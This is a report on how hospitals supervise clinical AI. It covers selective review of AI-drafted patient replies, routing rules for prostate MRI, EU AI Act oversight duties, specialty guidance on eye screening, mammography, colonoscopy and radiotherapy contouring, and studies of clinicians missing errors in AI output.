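At the same catch rate, reading fewer drafts lets more errors through, so selective review does better only if nurses catch a larger share of the errors in the drafts they read. The two designs catch the same share of all errors when 0.8 × c = 0.6, or c = 0.75, where c is the catch rate under selective review.

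The catch rate might rise if nurses review only 300 of the 1,000 drafts. Reading all 1,000 at two minutes each takes about 33 hours a week, and spending those hours on 300 drafts would give each one nearly seven minutes. The nurses would also see a harmful error about once in 19 drafts instead of once in 50, which might help them stay alert. A clinic that cuts the review hours and keeps to two minutes a draft has less reason to expect improvement. If the catch rate stays at 0.6, patients receive 2.4 more harmful errors a week than under full review.

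Better reviewers can't make up for a poor scoring tool. Four of the 20 errors are among the 700 drafts that nobody reads, so they reach patients however careful the nurses are. If the tool put only 60% of the errors into the review queue, nurses who caught every one of those would still do no better than nurses who read every draft and caught 60% of the errors. The last row of the table shows how badly the design performs when the tool is no better than chance.

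The clinic therefore needs to know s, and it can find out only by having someone read some of the drafts that would otherwise go out unread. A random 70 of the 700 drafts each week would contain 0.4 harmful errors, or about four in ten weeks. If s were really 0.7, the audit would find about six in that time. This difference is too small for the clinic to tell which value is right, so the audit would have to run for more than ten weeks.

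The formula counts every harmful error equally, although one neglected infection may matter more than several missed follow-up appointments. It also assumes that nurses never introduce harmful errors into good drafts. If they did so in one good draft in every 500 they read, full review would add about two errors a week and selective review about one every two weeks, which would favour selective review.

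Even the best row in the table leaves seven harmful errors a week. Before accepting this residual risk, the clinic should find out how many harmful errors its staff made when they wrote the replies themselves.

### Routing rules for a prostate scan

For selective review, the rule that decides which cases go to a person matters more than any other part of the protocol. Shojaei and colleagues work through such a rule for a system that looks for clinically significant cancer on prostate MRI. They model it on PI-CAI, an AI system from an international benchmarking challenge. It is semi-autonomous because some of its results stand without a radiologist's reading. Their routing rules come to this:

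| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| The AI rules out significant cancer with high confidence | Its result becomes the final diagnosis |
| The AI finds no significant cancer but has low confidence | A radiologist reads the scan |
| The AI finds that significant cancer is likely | A radiologist reads the scan |
| Images are missing, corrupted or distorted | A radiologist reads the scan, whatever the AI's result |
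| The AI's result does not seem to fit the scan | Staff send the case to a radiologist and record the reason |
| New clinical information raises suspicion after the AI has ruled cancer out | Staff send the case to a radiologist and keep the AI's result, the decision and the reason |
| The case falls into a random sample of ruled-out scans | A radiologist checks it afterwards |

A hospital writing a rule for another use could copy the structure of these protocols, which let only a narrow set of cases bypass a radiologist and send anything doubtful to a person by default. If a protocol instead listed the cases that need review, any problem its writers had not foreseen would go unreviewed.

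The rule about results that don't seem to fit the scan is the weak point, because it works only if somebody looks at the scan. When the AI has confidently ruled out cancer, the MRI operator may be the last person to see the images. Shojaei and colleagues ask operators to check image quality and flag distortions, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to spot a small tumour as well. The hospital therefore depends on the random sample to find confident mistakes, and on the urologists and pathologists, whom Shojaei and colleagues want to report cases where later findings contradict the AI.

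The rules also allow a partial shutdown. If the AI starts to miss more cancers with one scanner setting, the hospital can stop using it to rule out cancer on those scans and have radiologists read them until the manufacturer fixes the fault, while the rest of the service continues. This is possible only if the log records the scanner settings, the software version and the AI's confidence for each case.

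Shojaei and colleagues argue that having an expert read every scan would defeat the purpose of a semi-autonomous system. They accept leaving scans unread only if safeguards are in place and the system has been shown to rule out cancer reliably, particularly if it does so about as well as expert radiologists. They cite a modest cut of 12.5% in radiologists' workload from this kind of triage. This use belongs in Tier 3 because a missed cancer can kill. A cautious hospital would start by having radiologists read every scan while it collected its own evidence. The analysis is legal and contains no clinical data. It does not set a confidence cut-off or the size of the random sample, so each hospital has to choose both.

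### What EU law requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act limits how a hospital may supervise AI, though less than people often assume. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can supervise them, and Article 26 sets out the duties of organisations that use these systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, supervision must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A record summary may therefore need different supervision in intensive care than in a routine blood-pressure review. Autonomy matters because an insulin pump that changes the dose itself leaves less time to step in than software that only suggests a change.

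The developer may build the supervision measures into the product, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or both. The people who supervise must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it, and stop the system safely.

Article 14 doesn't require anyone to check each medical output. It requires case-by-case checks only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a list of suspects, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Because the legislators wrote no similar requirement for medicine, the Act appears to leave room for selective review, as long as the hospital can show that it suits the risk.

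Article 26 limits a hospital's choice of supervision rule. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* page, users of high-risk systems must take measures to follow the instructions for use. If a product's instructions require a radiologist to read every film, a hospital can't substitute a monthly audit. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) quotes the requirement that supervisors have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Support presumably includes time, so a hospital that adds AI review to a full clinic list may not meet this requirement. The hospital must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Fines for breaching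 the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Khan and Saeed (2026) explain in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that these duties apply to high-risk AI medical devices from 2 August 2028. Devices are high-risk if an outside body must assess them, and they include laboratory diagnostics. For the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the duties apply from 2 December 2027. Both dates matter to health services because Annex III includes systems that assess emergency calls or decide which patients get an ambulance first. Older guidance can give an outdated deadline. Dennstädt and colleagues gave August 2026 in guidance they published in June 2026, and the law changed the following month.

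The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and to member states' slow progress in setting up governance and assessment. It also allows the European Commission to limit AI Act duties where product law already gives equal protection. This power seems unlikely to remove the duty to supervise, because Shojaei and colleagues found no specific human oversight requirement in the EU's Medical Device Regulation, only a general safety provision that might imply a way to override the software.

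Some clinical AI will fall outside these rules. Khan and Saeed compare two tools built on the same language model. They think the one that drafts notes and letters from information clinicians supply is unlikely to count as a medical device, while the one that assesses patients' symptoms and advises them is probably a high-risk device. The invented clinic's reply tool may or may not count as a device, depending on whether its drafts give advice about the individual patient.

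The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies to both. Article 22 protects people from certain significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Khan and Saeed warn that a clinician's formal involvement may not be enough if she routinely defers to the AI, so a hospital can't assume that her signature takes a decision outside Article 22.

How inspectors will judge compliance with Article 14 is still undecided. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive tests of whether the supervision works. A protocol containing only the sentence "a clinician must review the output" might pass a checklist, but it would give a hospital almost nothing to test.

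### From "a clinician must review" to a usable clause

That sentence leaves out which clinician reviews the output, what she has in front of her, how long she has, what she may change, and what happens when she is off sick. For the invented clinic, a clause that covers these points might read:

> A registered nurse who has passed the clinic's message-review test reads every draft before it goes to the patient. The screen shows the draft beside the patient's message, current medicines, allergies and last three consultations. The nurse finishes the review within one working day of the message's arrival. Without asking permission, she may edit the draft, discard it and write her own reply, or pass the message to the duty doctor. When she changes the medical content or discards a draft, she selects a reason from a short list. If no qualified nurse is on shift, or more than 90 drafts are waiting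 for review, the shift lead switches off the drafting tool and the duty doctor takes over the waiting messages. Nobody may send an unreviewed draft.

The rule deliberately makes a single role responsible for each draft. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for documenting supervision. Trying it on a hiring system with two designated overseers revealed a risk that sharing responsibility could lead neither to take it. Shojaei and colleagues caution that handing supervision to less experienced staff may only move the workload and create new risks, so the clinic tests its nurses on this task instead of relying on their job title.

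The clause specifies what the screen must show because a nurse who sees only the draft can correct its spelling and tone but can't tell that it ignores an allergy. Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring into three conditions: the relevant information is available, the person notices it, and the person interprets it correctly. A protocol can guarantee the first by listing what must be on the screen. Noticing and interpreting depend more on the layout, the nurse's training and the time she has. She can miss relevant information in a long record just as she would if the record were missing, so the clause asks for the last three consultations rather than the whole file.

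The deadline has to fall before the output can do harm. One working day is reasonable for a question about a routine blood test. For an AI dose suggestion in intensive care, the deadline would be before the nurse gives the drug, however soon that is.

Authority to override the AI means little if a nurse gets into trouble for using it. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, and they warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. If the clinic ranks its nurses by drafts cleared per hour, the sentence saying they need nobody's permission to override won't protect patients. The list of reasons is short so that nurses can record a correction in seconds. Shojaei and colleagues recommend the same short record for scans: the AI's output, whether anyone overrode it, and a brief reason.

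The last part of the clause, on what happens when nobody is free, is the easiest to forget. The clinic expects 300 drafts a week in the queue, or about 60 a working day. But the number varies even when the scoring tool's cut-off is fixed, and in a bad flu week the tool might send 450, or 90 a working day. Without a written fallback, a tired shift lead will be tempted to release the backlog unread, reasoning that most of the drafts are fine. Switching the tool off returns the clinic to its old way of working, which is slower but familiar. The fallback also has to be realistic. If the duty doctor has no time for 90 messages, the clinic needs a bank nurse on call or a smaller AI service.

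Other uses need different fallbacks. When nobody is free to open a flagged chest X-ray, holding it would be dangerous, so the protocol should send it to an on-call radiologist or a remote reading service.

### AMIA's four loops

A nurse working through a queue can't fix a badly designed screen, choose the cut-off or notice that the error rate has doubled since spring. AMIA argues in its draft policy positions that checking the output is not enough, because a clinician has so little information during any one interaction. It says the phrase "human in the loop" is widely endorsed but poorly defined, and proposes four loops instead. The last column applies them to the invented clinic.

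| Loop | What people decide or do | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Clinicians and patients help to shape the tool and refine it | Nurses and patients try out the review screen and the wording of replies |
| Clinical | Someone starts the tool, receives the output, and accepts, changes or overrides it | The nurse applies the review clause |
| Governance | Someone approves the tool and decides what evidence it needs and which trade-offs are acceptable | A committee chooses between reading 300 drafts and reading all 1,000 |
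| Learning | Someone monitors performance, audits accuracy and fairness, and manages updates | A named doctor leads the audit of unread drafts |

The scheme is useful mainly because it shows which loops a protocol has left unassigned. A hospital that has written only a review clause has covered the clinical loop but assigned nobody to the other three. But AMIA addresses its positions to policymakers and doesn't specify how many staff or hours each loop needs. In a small clinic, the same two people may cover all four loops, so somebody from outside should probably look at the audit results.

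AMIA also wants humans to review the explanations and documentation that a system provides, not leave this only to a second AI. By that standard, the clinic's selective design would be hard to defend without its audit, because only a scoring tool would check the 700 unread drafts.

The loops also have to connect. Gaube and colleagues show how this might work in radiology. A radiologist overrides a wrong result and reports it. A safety officer who sees similar reports looks for a pattern, and a governance committee restricts the AI to certain groups of patients. The clinical lead suspends the AI for the affected conditions and informs the vendor. In the invented clinic, a nurse who has discarded three drafts for the same mistake needs to know whom to tell, and that person needs the authority to stop the tool the same day.

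A software update can change the supervision rule without anyone at the hospital editing the protocol. If a new version of the prostate system changes the confidence threshold, more scans may suddenly go without a radiologist's review. Shojaei and colleagues recommend that the hospital record who approved such a change, what they checked, and whether they added temporary safeguards, such as sending borderline cases to radiologists.

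## What specialty guidelines require in four uses

Specialist bodies have already taken positions on some common uses of AI, so a hospital doesn't have to work out every supervision rule from its own risk grades. These positions differ widely. The American Diabetes Association accepts software that clears a patient's eye photographs without a human reader. NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, accepts AI-drawn outlines for radiotherapy only if a professional reviews them. In breast screening, a large Swedish trial has tested a rule that leaves most mammograms with one reader instead of two. In colonoscopy, three panels considered much the same evidence on AI, and each reached a different conclusion.

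### Diabetic eye screening

In diabetic retinopathy, high blood sugar damages the small vessels of the retina, which can leak fluid into its centre (macular oedema). People may notice nothing even when the damage threatens their sight, so they need regular checks. The current American standard is in the American Diabetes Association's *Retinopathy, Neuropathy, and Foot Care* (2026), a chapter of guidance that the association revises at least once a year. The association calls FDA-approved AI an appropriate way to screen, provided the programme can refer patients promptly for a full eye examination. It grades this recommendation B, the second of its four grades.

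A trained eye professional, a technician at a reading centre or an approved AI program may interpret the photographs. A family practice can therefore take the photographs, run the software and, if the result is normal, book the patient's next screening without anyone trained in eye disease looking at them.

| Result from the software | Who must see the patient |
|---|---|
| No more than mild retinopathy | Nobody before the next scheduled check |
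| More than mild retinopathy, or macular oedema | An eye specialist, in person |
| Photographs too poor to read | An eye specialist, in person |

This is selective review, but the association wants patients with abnormal results examined, so a second look at the photographs isn't enough. It also recommends, at grade A, promptly referring anyone with moderate or worse retinopathy, or any macular oedema, to an ophthalmologist experienced in the disease. "More than mild" is practically the same threshold as "moderate or worse", so a protocol could book patients with positive results directly with an ophthalmologist.

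The chapter is less clear about what a normal AI result replaces. The association describes AI as an alternative to traditional screening, but in the same passage it warns that photographs are no substitute for a dilated examination, in which a specialist widens the pupils with drops and inspects the eye. It calls for that examination at the start and every year afterwards, which, read strictly, would leave the AI nothing to replace. A workable reading is that every patient has a dilated examination first (at diagnosis in type 2 diabetes, five years after onset in type 1) and the software then handles later checks for people without retinopathy. People with retinopathy stay with the specialist. A hospital that adopts this reading should write it down, because a colleague could fairly read the chapter strictly.

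The first dilated examination can also detect glaucoma and cataract, which develop earlier and more often in people with diabetes. The software looks only for retinopathy and macular oedema, so a normal AI result is no evidence about whether a patient has glaucoma or cataract.

The association names three approved systems, AEYE-DS, EyeArt and LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), and notes that each has a published prospective, multicentre trial of its accuracy. The review *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* gives figures for two of the systems. The lower half of this table applies those figures to 1,000 people, assuming 100 have disease the software should detect.

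| | IDx-DR | EyeArt |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 96% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88% |
| People with disease, referred | 87 | 96 |
| People with disease, missed | 13 | 4 |
| People without it, referred | 84 | 108 |

The two figures come from separate studies, so they don't show that one product is better. With either product, about half of the referred patients don't have the disease, and specialists examine roughly a fifth of the 1,000 people instead of all of them. Patients referred by mistake attend an unnecessary appointment. A missed case usually goes undetected until the next photograph a year later, but retinopathy tends to progress slowly enough to make that delay tolerable. The association cites a study in which people with well-managed type 2 diabetes had little risk of significant retinopathy for three years after a normal examination.

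A year between eye examinations is too long for some patients. Retinopathy can worsen quickly in pregnancy. In studies the association cites, existing early-stage disease worsened in 31 of every 100 pregnancies. The association recommends an eye examination before pregnancy and another in the first trimester. It also recommends one when doctors intensify treatment to lower blood sugar, since a rapid fall can worsen retinopathy at first. The association doesn't exclude these patients from AI screening, but under a cautious protocol, they would see a specialist.

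Scotland has applied a similar rule to a national service. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Corneal Confocal Microscopy*, a 2022 review, software called iGradingM replaced the first human grader there. People graded only the images it flagged for possible disease, and manual grading fell by more than 35%. Both the Scottish service and the American standard let software clear people but leave the diagnosis to a human.

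The trials measured whether the software agreed with expert grading, not how many people kept their sight, and the association acknowledges that the benefits and best use of AI screening are not yet fully determined. The benefit depends heavily on what happens after a positive result. If half the people a practice refers never see a specialist, even software that makes no errors can help only half of those who need treatment. This is presumably why the association included the referral pathway in the recommendation itself.

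### Breast screening and the MASAI trial

Lund University explains that two breast radiologists read each mammogram in traditional screening, and that breast radiologists are scarce. The Mammography Screening with AI trial, or MASAI, tested whether software could identify which mammograms need two readers. It ran within Sweden's national screening programme and randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or the usual two readers.

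The AI gave each mammogram in its half of the trial a risk score from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The trial can't separate the effects of the scores and the marks, so a screening service that bought only the scores couldn't count on the same results.

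A screening test's failure can go unnoticed until doctors diagnose an interval cancer, which is a cancer that screening did not detect and that is diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers |
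|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The investigators designed the trial to test whether AI-supported reading was worse than two readers by more than a set margin, and it was not. Much of the press coverage led with a 12% fall in interval cancers, but with about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 cancers against 93, and chance could easily produce a gap of 11. A hospital can rely on the finding that removing most second readings did not lead to more missed cancers. AusDoc also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes and 21% fewer large ones, which is encouraging, though these percentages are based on small numbers.

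The gain in sensitivity is more certain. *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) summarises the trial's earlier papers, which reported 29% more cancers detected at screening with AI. Combined with the sensitivity figures, this implies about 338 cancers found at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found afterwards. The remaining 65 were probably a mixture of cancers that the next round would have found and cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Two years of follow-up isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds, and treating the second kind is unnecessary.

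False alarms did not increase. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so about 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer were recalled unnecessarily in each. Total recalls can have risen only slightly, by the number of extra cancers detected.

The reading workload fell by 44% in the interim analysis that Kohli cites. A 44% cut from two readings per woman leaves about 1.1, so roughly nine women in ten had a single reader, and every woman had at least one. MASAI therefore supports dropping the second radiologist for low scores, but it provides no evidence about mammograms that nobody reads. A health service short of radiologists will be tempted to use the same scores to select the lowest-risk mammograms for no reading at all.

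MASAI is also a trial, not a guideline. The researchers think the findings could justify using AI in screening programmes, particularly where staff are short, ecancer reports. They tested one commercial product in one country, Sweden. A hospital in a national programme that requires two readers can't drop one until the programme changes its rule, and some programmes want their own evidence first. In February 2025, the UK government announced a trial with almost 700,000 women to find out whether one specialist with AI can do the work of two. A programme that adopted the Swedish rule would have to copy it closely, including the score at which a second reader is added, because a higher cut-off would be a different and untested rule.

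### Colonoscopy: three panels, one body of evidence

During a colonoscopy, the doctor looks for polyps, which are small growths on the bowel wall, and removes them. One type, the adenoma, can turn into cancer over years. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software marks possible polyps on the live video. The doctor checks each mark and decides whether there is anything to remove, so case-by-case review is already part of the procedure, and nobody has proposed dropping that review. The guideline panels disagreed about whether to use the software at all.

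Computer-aided detection usually helps doctors find more adenomas. This table compares trials in which it did with trials in which it did not. Baydili and colleagues describe all but the third trial, which comes from *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*.

| Trial | Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLO-DETECT, 12 NHS hospitals in England | People with at least one adenoma found | 56.6% | 48.4% |
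| Six centres, 3,059 people without symptoms | People with at least one adenoma found | 39.9% | 32.4% |
| Seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, 497 people analysed | People with at least one adenoma found | 38.4% | 37.7% |
| Spanish screening programme | Procedures that found advanced growths | 34.8% | 34.6% |
| TIMELY, people with Lynch syndrome (a high inherited risk) | Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.64 | 0.64 |

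Experienced endoscopists did the examinations in the third trial. Baydili and colleagues suggest that in the last two trials, careful inspection and high baseline performance may have left the software little to add. The Spanish result is the most awkward for advocates of CADe because the software found more small growths but no more advanced ones, which are the most likely to become cancer.

According to The Hospitalist (2025), the American review pooled 41 randomised trials with about 32,000 participants, and doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.8% of people when they used CADe and 37.4% when they did not. None of the trials counted later cancers or deaths, so the panels relied on a computer model for those outcomes.

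The model simulated 100,000 people aged 60 to 69 for ten years after a colonoscopy. Its crucial step was estimating how many cancers are prevented by finding more adenomas. Observational research had found that patients of doctors who find more adenomas get less bowel cancer later, and the modellers assumed that patients get the same protection when a doctor's detection rises because of AI. This may overestimate the benefit, because a doctor who finds many adenomas unaided is probably careful in other ways, such as removing them completely, and software that marks small polyps doesn't make doctors more careful. The modellers also assumed that everyone attends every follow-up.

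It produced these estimates for every 10,000 people:

| Over ten years | Without CADe | With CADe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer |
| People needing surveillance colonoscopies | | | 635 more |

About 58 more people need repeat colonoscopies for each cancer prevented, and about 318 more for each death prevented. Doctors would also remove more polyps that would never have caused harm. The European statement's table gives the correct figure for deaths, but a sentence in its text reverses the two numbers.

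In *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*, the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) panel makes no recommendation for or against CADe because the evidence on cancers and deaths is of very low certainty. Healio's *AGA stuck in neutral on AI-assisted colonoscopy guidance; ‘close tradeoff’ of cost/benefit* (2025) quotes a second reason, the close balance between desirable and undesirable effects. The AGA adds that clinicians should not feel obliged to use CADe.

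By contrast, an international panel working with *The BMJ* suggests against routine use of computer-aided detection (CADe) in *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025). The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) later used the panel's evidence but recommends CADe, by 13 votes to 6, in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*. Both recommendations are weak, meaning that the panels expect reasonable patients and doctors to make different choices.

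| Panel | Recommendation | Who took part | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGA | None, for or against | A multidisciplinary American panel | Adults having a colonoscopy |
| BMJ | Weak, against routine use | 3 patients, 11 healthcare providers and 7 methodologists | Adults having a colonoscopy for any reason |
| ESGE | Weak, for use | 19 voters, all European colonoscopy experts | Screening and surveillance only |

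Shahnaz Sultan, who led the AGA panel, and her AGA colleague Dennis Shung also helped write the BMJ guideline, so the split doesn't come from panels being unaware of one another's work. The panels arrived at nearly the same numbers but weighed the benefits and harms differently. The BMJ panel gave more weight to avoiding extra colonoscopies, anxiety and overdiagnosis, which are likely, than to a reduction in cancer that may not exist. The ESGE majority gave more weight to even a small and uncertain chance of avoiding cancer or death. Larry Kim, the AGA's president-elect, who took no part in its guideline, told GI & Hepatology News that "when evidence for benefit is uncertain, underlying values are critical."

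The two panels that took a side both based their position on what "most well-informed patients" would want, but they made opposite guesses. According to the ESGE statement, the BMJ panel found no relevant studies of patients' preferences about CADe, so both panels inferred those preferences. A good survey could therefore shift these guidelines about as much as another trial of adenoma detection would. The survey would have to describe the tradeoff to patients in plain terms, such as one fewer cancer for 58 more people in surveillance.

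Procedure also mattered. The ESGE panel could vote only for or against, not for "no recommendation", so a European expert who shared the AGA's doubts had to pick a side or abstain. The BMJ panel considered individual patients and left costs and access to a later update, while the AGA weighed resources from the start. The ESGE chose its panel from society members with expertise in colonoscopy and familiarity with CADe. It barred members with financial interests in CADe products from voting, but specialists who find polyps for a living may still value finding them more than a patient would.

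Whether panels agree about CADe depends heavily on the question they are asked. In an earlier vote, held in December 2023 for the *Asia-Pacific consensus on the use of artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening*, 93% of voters chose one of the two strongest levels of agreement with the statement that CADe has been shown to improve adenoma detection. The sceptical panels would also accept that statement, which does not address whether patients are better off.

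This disagreement leaves a hospital free to decide whether to buy CADe, since no guideline requires or forbids it. Before buying, the hospital could measure how often its endoscopists find adenomas, since a unit with low or uneven detection has more to gain than one full of experts. It should also find trials of the particular product. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, a 2026 systematic review, analyses each system separately because the underlying algorithms differ, whereas the panels judged CADe as a class. A hospital that has the software can make its use optional. Kim's practice group does this at its affiliated hospitals, where doctors may use it for selected patients or not at all. The group has so far chosen not to install it in its own endoscopy centres. Optional use also gives endoscopists some practice without AI, which may help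 protect their unaided skill.

Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx), a related tool, comes closer to replacing a human judgment. It predicts whether a polyp is the kind that can become cancer. If doctors could trust it, they could throw away tiny polyps without sending them to a laboratory, or leave harmless ones in place. The 2026 review identified no guidance that recommends CADx. Baydili and colleagues describe a trial at several centres in which experienced endoscopists judged polyps correctly 75.2% of the time and the software 71.6%. When the two agreed, they were right 78.1% of the time, which means they were still wrong about more than one in five polyps. A laboratory can settle the question in a few days, so hospitals seem to have little reason to give up that check yet.

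### Radiotherapy contouring

Before radiotherapy, someone outlines the target and the nearby healthy organs on a planning scan, a step called contouring. A computer then works out how to deliver the dose to the target while sparing the organs. The outlines are its only information about where the target and organs begin and end. Drawing them by hand is slow, and AI can produce a first set in minutes.

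NICE assessed these products in 2023 through its early value route, which is for promising technology with limited evidence. It provisionally allowed the NHS to use a number of them while more evidence is gathered, on condition that a healthcare professional reviews the contours. This condition amounts to prior review for every patient.

The condition fits the kinds of errors that occur in contours. Suppose the software outlines the spinal cord correctly on most slices of the scan but stops too early at the bottom. The planning computer will treat the missing length as ordinary tissue and may send a damaging dose through it at every session. If the outline of the tumour is too small, its edge gets too little radiation and the cancer may return. In either case, the patient feels nothing unusual during treatment.

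Later checks offer less protection than one would expect from how many there are. A physicist who confirms that the plan respects the dose limit for the spinal cord is checking the dose to the cord as outlined. Imaging before each session shows whether the patient is lying in the right position. Both checks can pass when the outline is wrong. A colleague who reviews the outlines afresh could catch the error, but that is one more human review of the same outlines.

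It is also difficult to prove that the software is good enough to go unchecked. Two experienced oncologists will often draw different outlines of the same tumour, and both may be acceptable. A study can measure how much the AI's outline overlaps with one expert's, but an outline with high overlap can still be wrong by a few millimetres beside the spinal cord, where small errors matter, and a lower overlap may reflect only a difference in style. Organs with sharp edges, such as the lungs, are easier to judge than tumours, so a department may reasonably ask for a closer check of the tumour outline.

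Review takes relatively little time here. If an oncologist takes an hour to contour a case by hand and 20 minutes to check and correct the AI's version, the department saves 40 minutes a patient while still reviewing every contour. Dropping the review would save only 20 more minutes, which isn't worth it given what the review protects against. But the review protects patients only if people use the time, and a department that books five minutes for the check has changed the rule without admitting it.

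A local protocol has to add detail to NICE's condition. It should name the role that reviews each structure, require that person to scroll through every slice, and block the plan until the reviewer has recorded approval. It should also cover the scans on which the software is most likely to fail, such as those of patients with a metal hip, a missing organ or unusual anatomy after surgery. For these, the oncologist may do better to draw the outlines from scratch.

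### Why one use lost its reader and another kept it

The four uses differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to attribute their different rules to any single factor. No body has published a common test that produced all of these rules, so the comparison is an inference from the reasons for each rule and the circumstances in which it applies.

| | Eye screening | Breast screening | Colonoscopy (CADe) | Contouring |
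|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI decides | Whether the patient needs an eye specialist | Whether one or two radiologists read | Where to look for a polyp | A draft outline |
| Human check of each case | None for a normal result | At least one reader | The endoscopist judges every mark | A professional reviews every outline |
| Standard to test it against | Expert grading on a set scale | Cancers found, at screening or later | Laboratory report on the polyp | Experts' outlines, which vary |
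| Cost of a miss | Delayed treatment, possibly lost sight | A later and perhaps larger cancer | A cancer years later | Wrong dose at every session |
| What may catch it later | The next regular screening | Symptoms or the next round | The next colonoscopy, if there is one | Little that doesn't rely on the same outline |

A narrow task clearly helped eye screening, because the software answers one question and its makers could test exactly that. But this can't be the whole explanation, since CADe and the AI that scores mammograms also have narrow tasks.

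The chance to catch an error later seems to matter more. Diabetic eye disease usually progresses slowly, and patients return for screening throughout their lives, so the software or a person can catch a missed case at the next photograph. Radiotherapy ends within weeks, which leaves less time to catch an error. Breast screening also repeats, but a cancer can grow and spread between rounds. That may be why even an ambitious trial kept one radiologist on every case.

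The time a check takes relative to the work itself has the same effect, although guideline panels seldom discuss it. A specialist who checks an AI reading of a retinal photograph has to read the photograph herself, so reviewing every normal result would cancel the benefit of using AI. Correcting a contour is much quicker than drawing one, so NICE could keep the review and the NHS would still save time. Where checking takes as long as doing the work, one compromise is to remove one of two readings, as MASAI's investigators did.

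The uses also differ in what care patients would get without the AI. The American Diabetes Association supports remote and automated reading partly because some areas have few eye specialists, and patients there may otherwise go without screening. For them, an AI that misses 13 of every 100 cases is better than no examination. A radiotherapy patient always has an oncologist, so an unchecked contour is worse than the care he would otherwise get.

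These conditions don't transfer easily to other uses that also clear people as normal. Autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays, which some European hospitals may use and British ones consider unlawful, differs from eye screening because a chest X-ray can show dozens of diseases, and the patient usually has symptoms and no appointment for another X-ray the next year. A team that wanted to cite the diabetes guideline as a precedent would have to build the arrangements that guideline is based on having, starting with a reliable way to bring back wrongly cleared patients.

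## Why human review misses AI errors, and what improves it

NICE lets the NHS use AI contours on condition that a professional reviews them, which assumes that the professional will notice a wrong one. Researchers have tested that assumption in several kinds of clinical work by giving clinicians AI output with known errors and counting how many they caught. Reviewers caught about a third of the errors in one simulation and a large majority in some other settings. Much of the difference probably depends on what the reviewer could see besides the AI's output.

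### Twenty doctors, eighteen drafts, four errors

In 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to review AI drafts of replies to patients, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each doctor received 18 patient messages with draft replies, edited the drafts as they saw fit, and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, listed in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth answered a message about a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days, with general advice about stomach viruses.

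At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and on average they missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Only five noticed the problem in the reply about the child, and only one corrected all four drafts. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

A catch rate of one third is far below the 60% assumed for the invented clinic that uses AI to draft replies. At that rate, nurses who read every draft would let about 13 harmful errors a week reach patients instead of eight. Reviewers might catch an even smaller share in real inboxes, because more than a fifth of the drafts in the simulation were faulty and reviewers tend to relax when errors are rarer. But no patient was at risk in the simulation, and doctors may take more care with people they know. The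 estimate is also rough because it comes from only twenty doctors and four errors. All the doctors worked from AI drafts, so the simulation can't show whether they would have made fewer mistakes writing the replies themselves.

### Training did not protect doctors from a chatbot's errors

The obvious remedy is to teach clinicians how language models fail. In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on what these models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*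 reports these results:

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct diagnosis named first | 90.5% | 76.1% |

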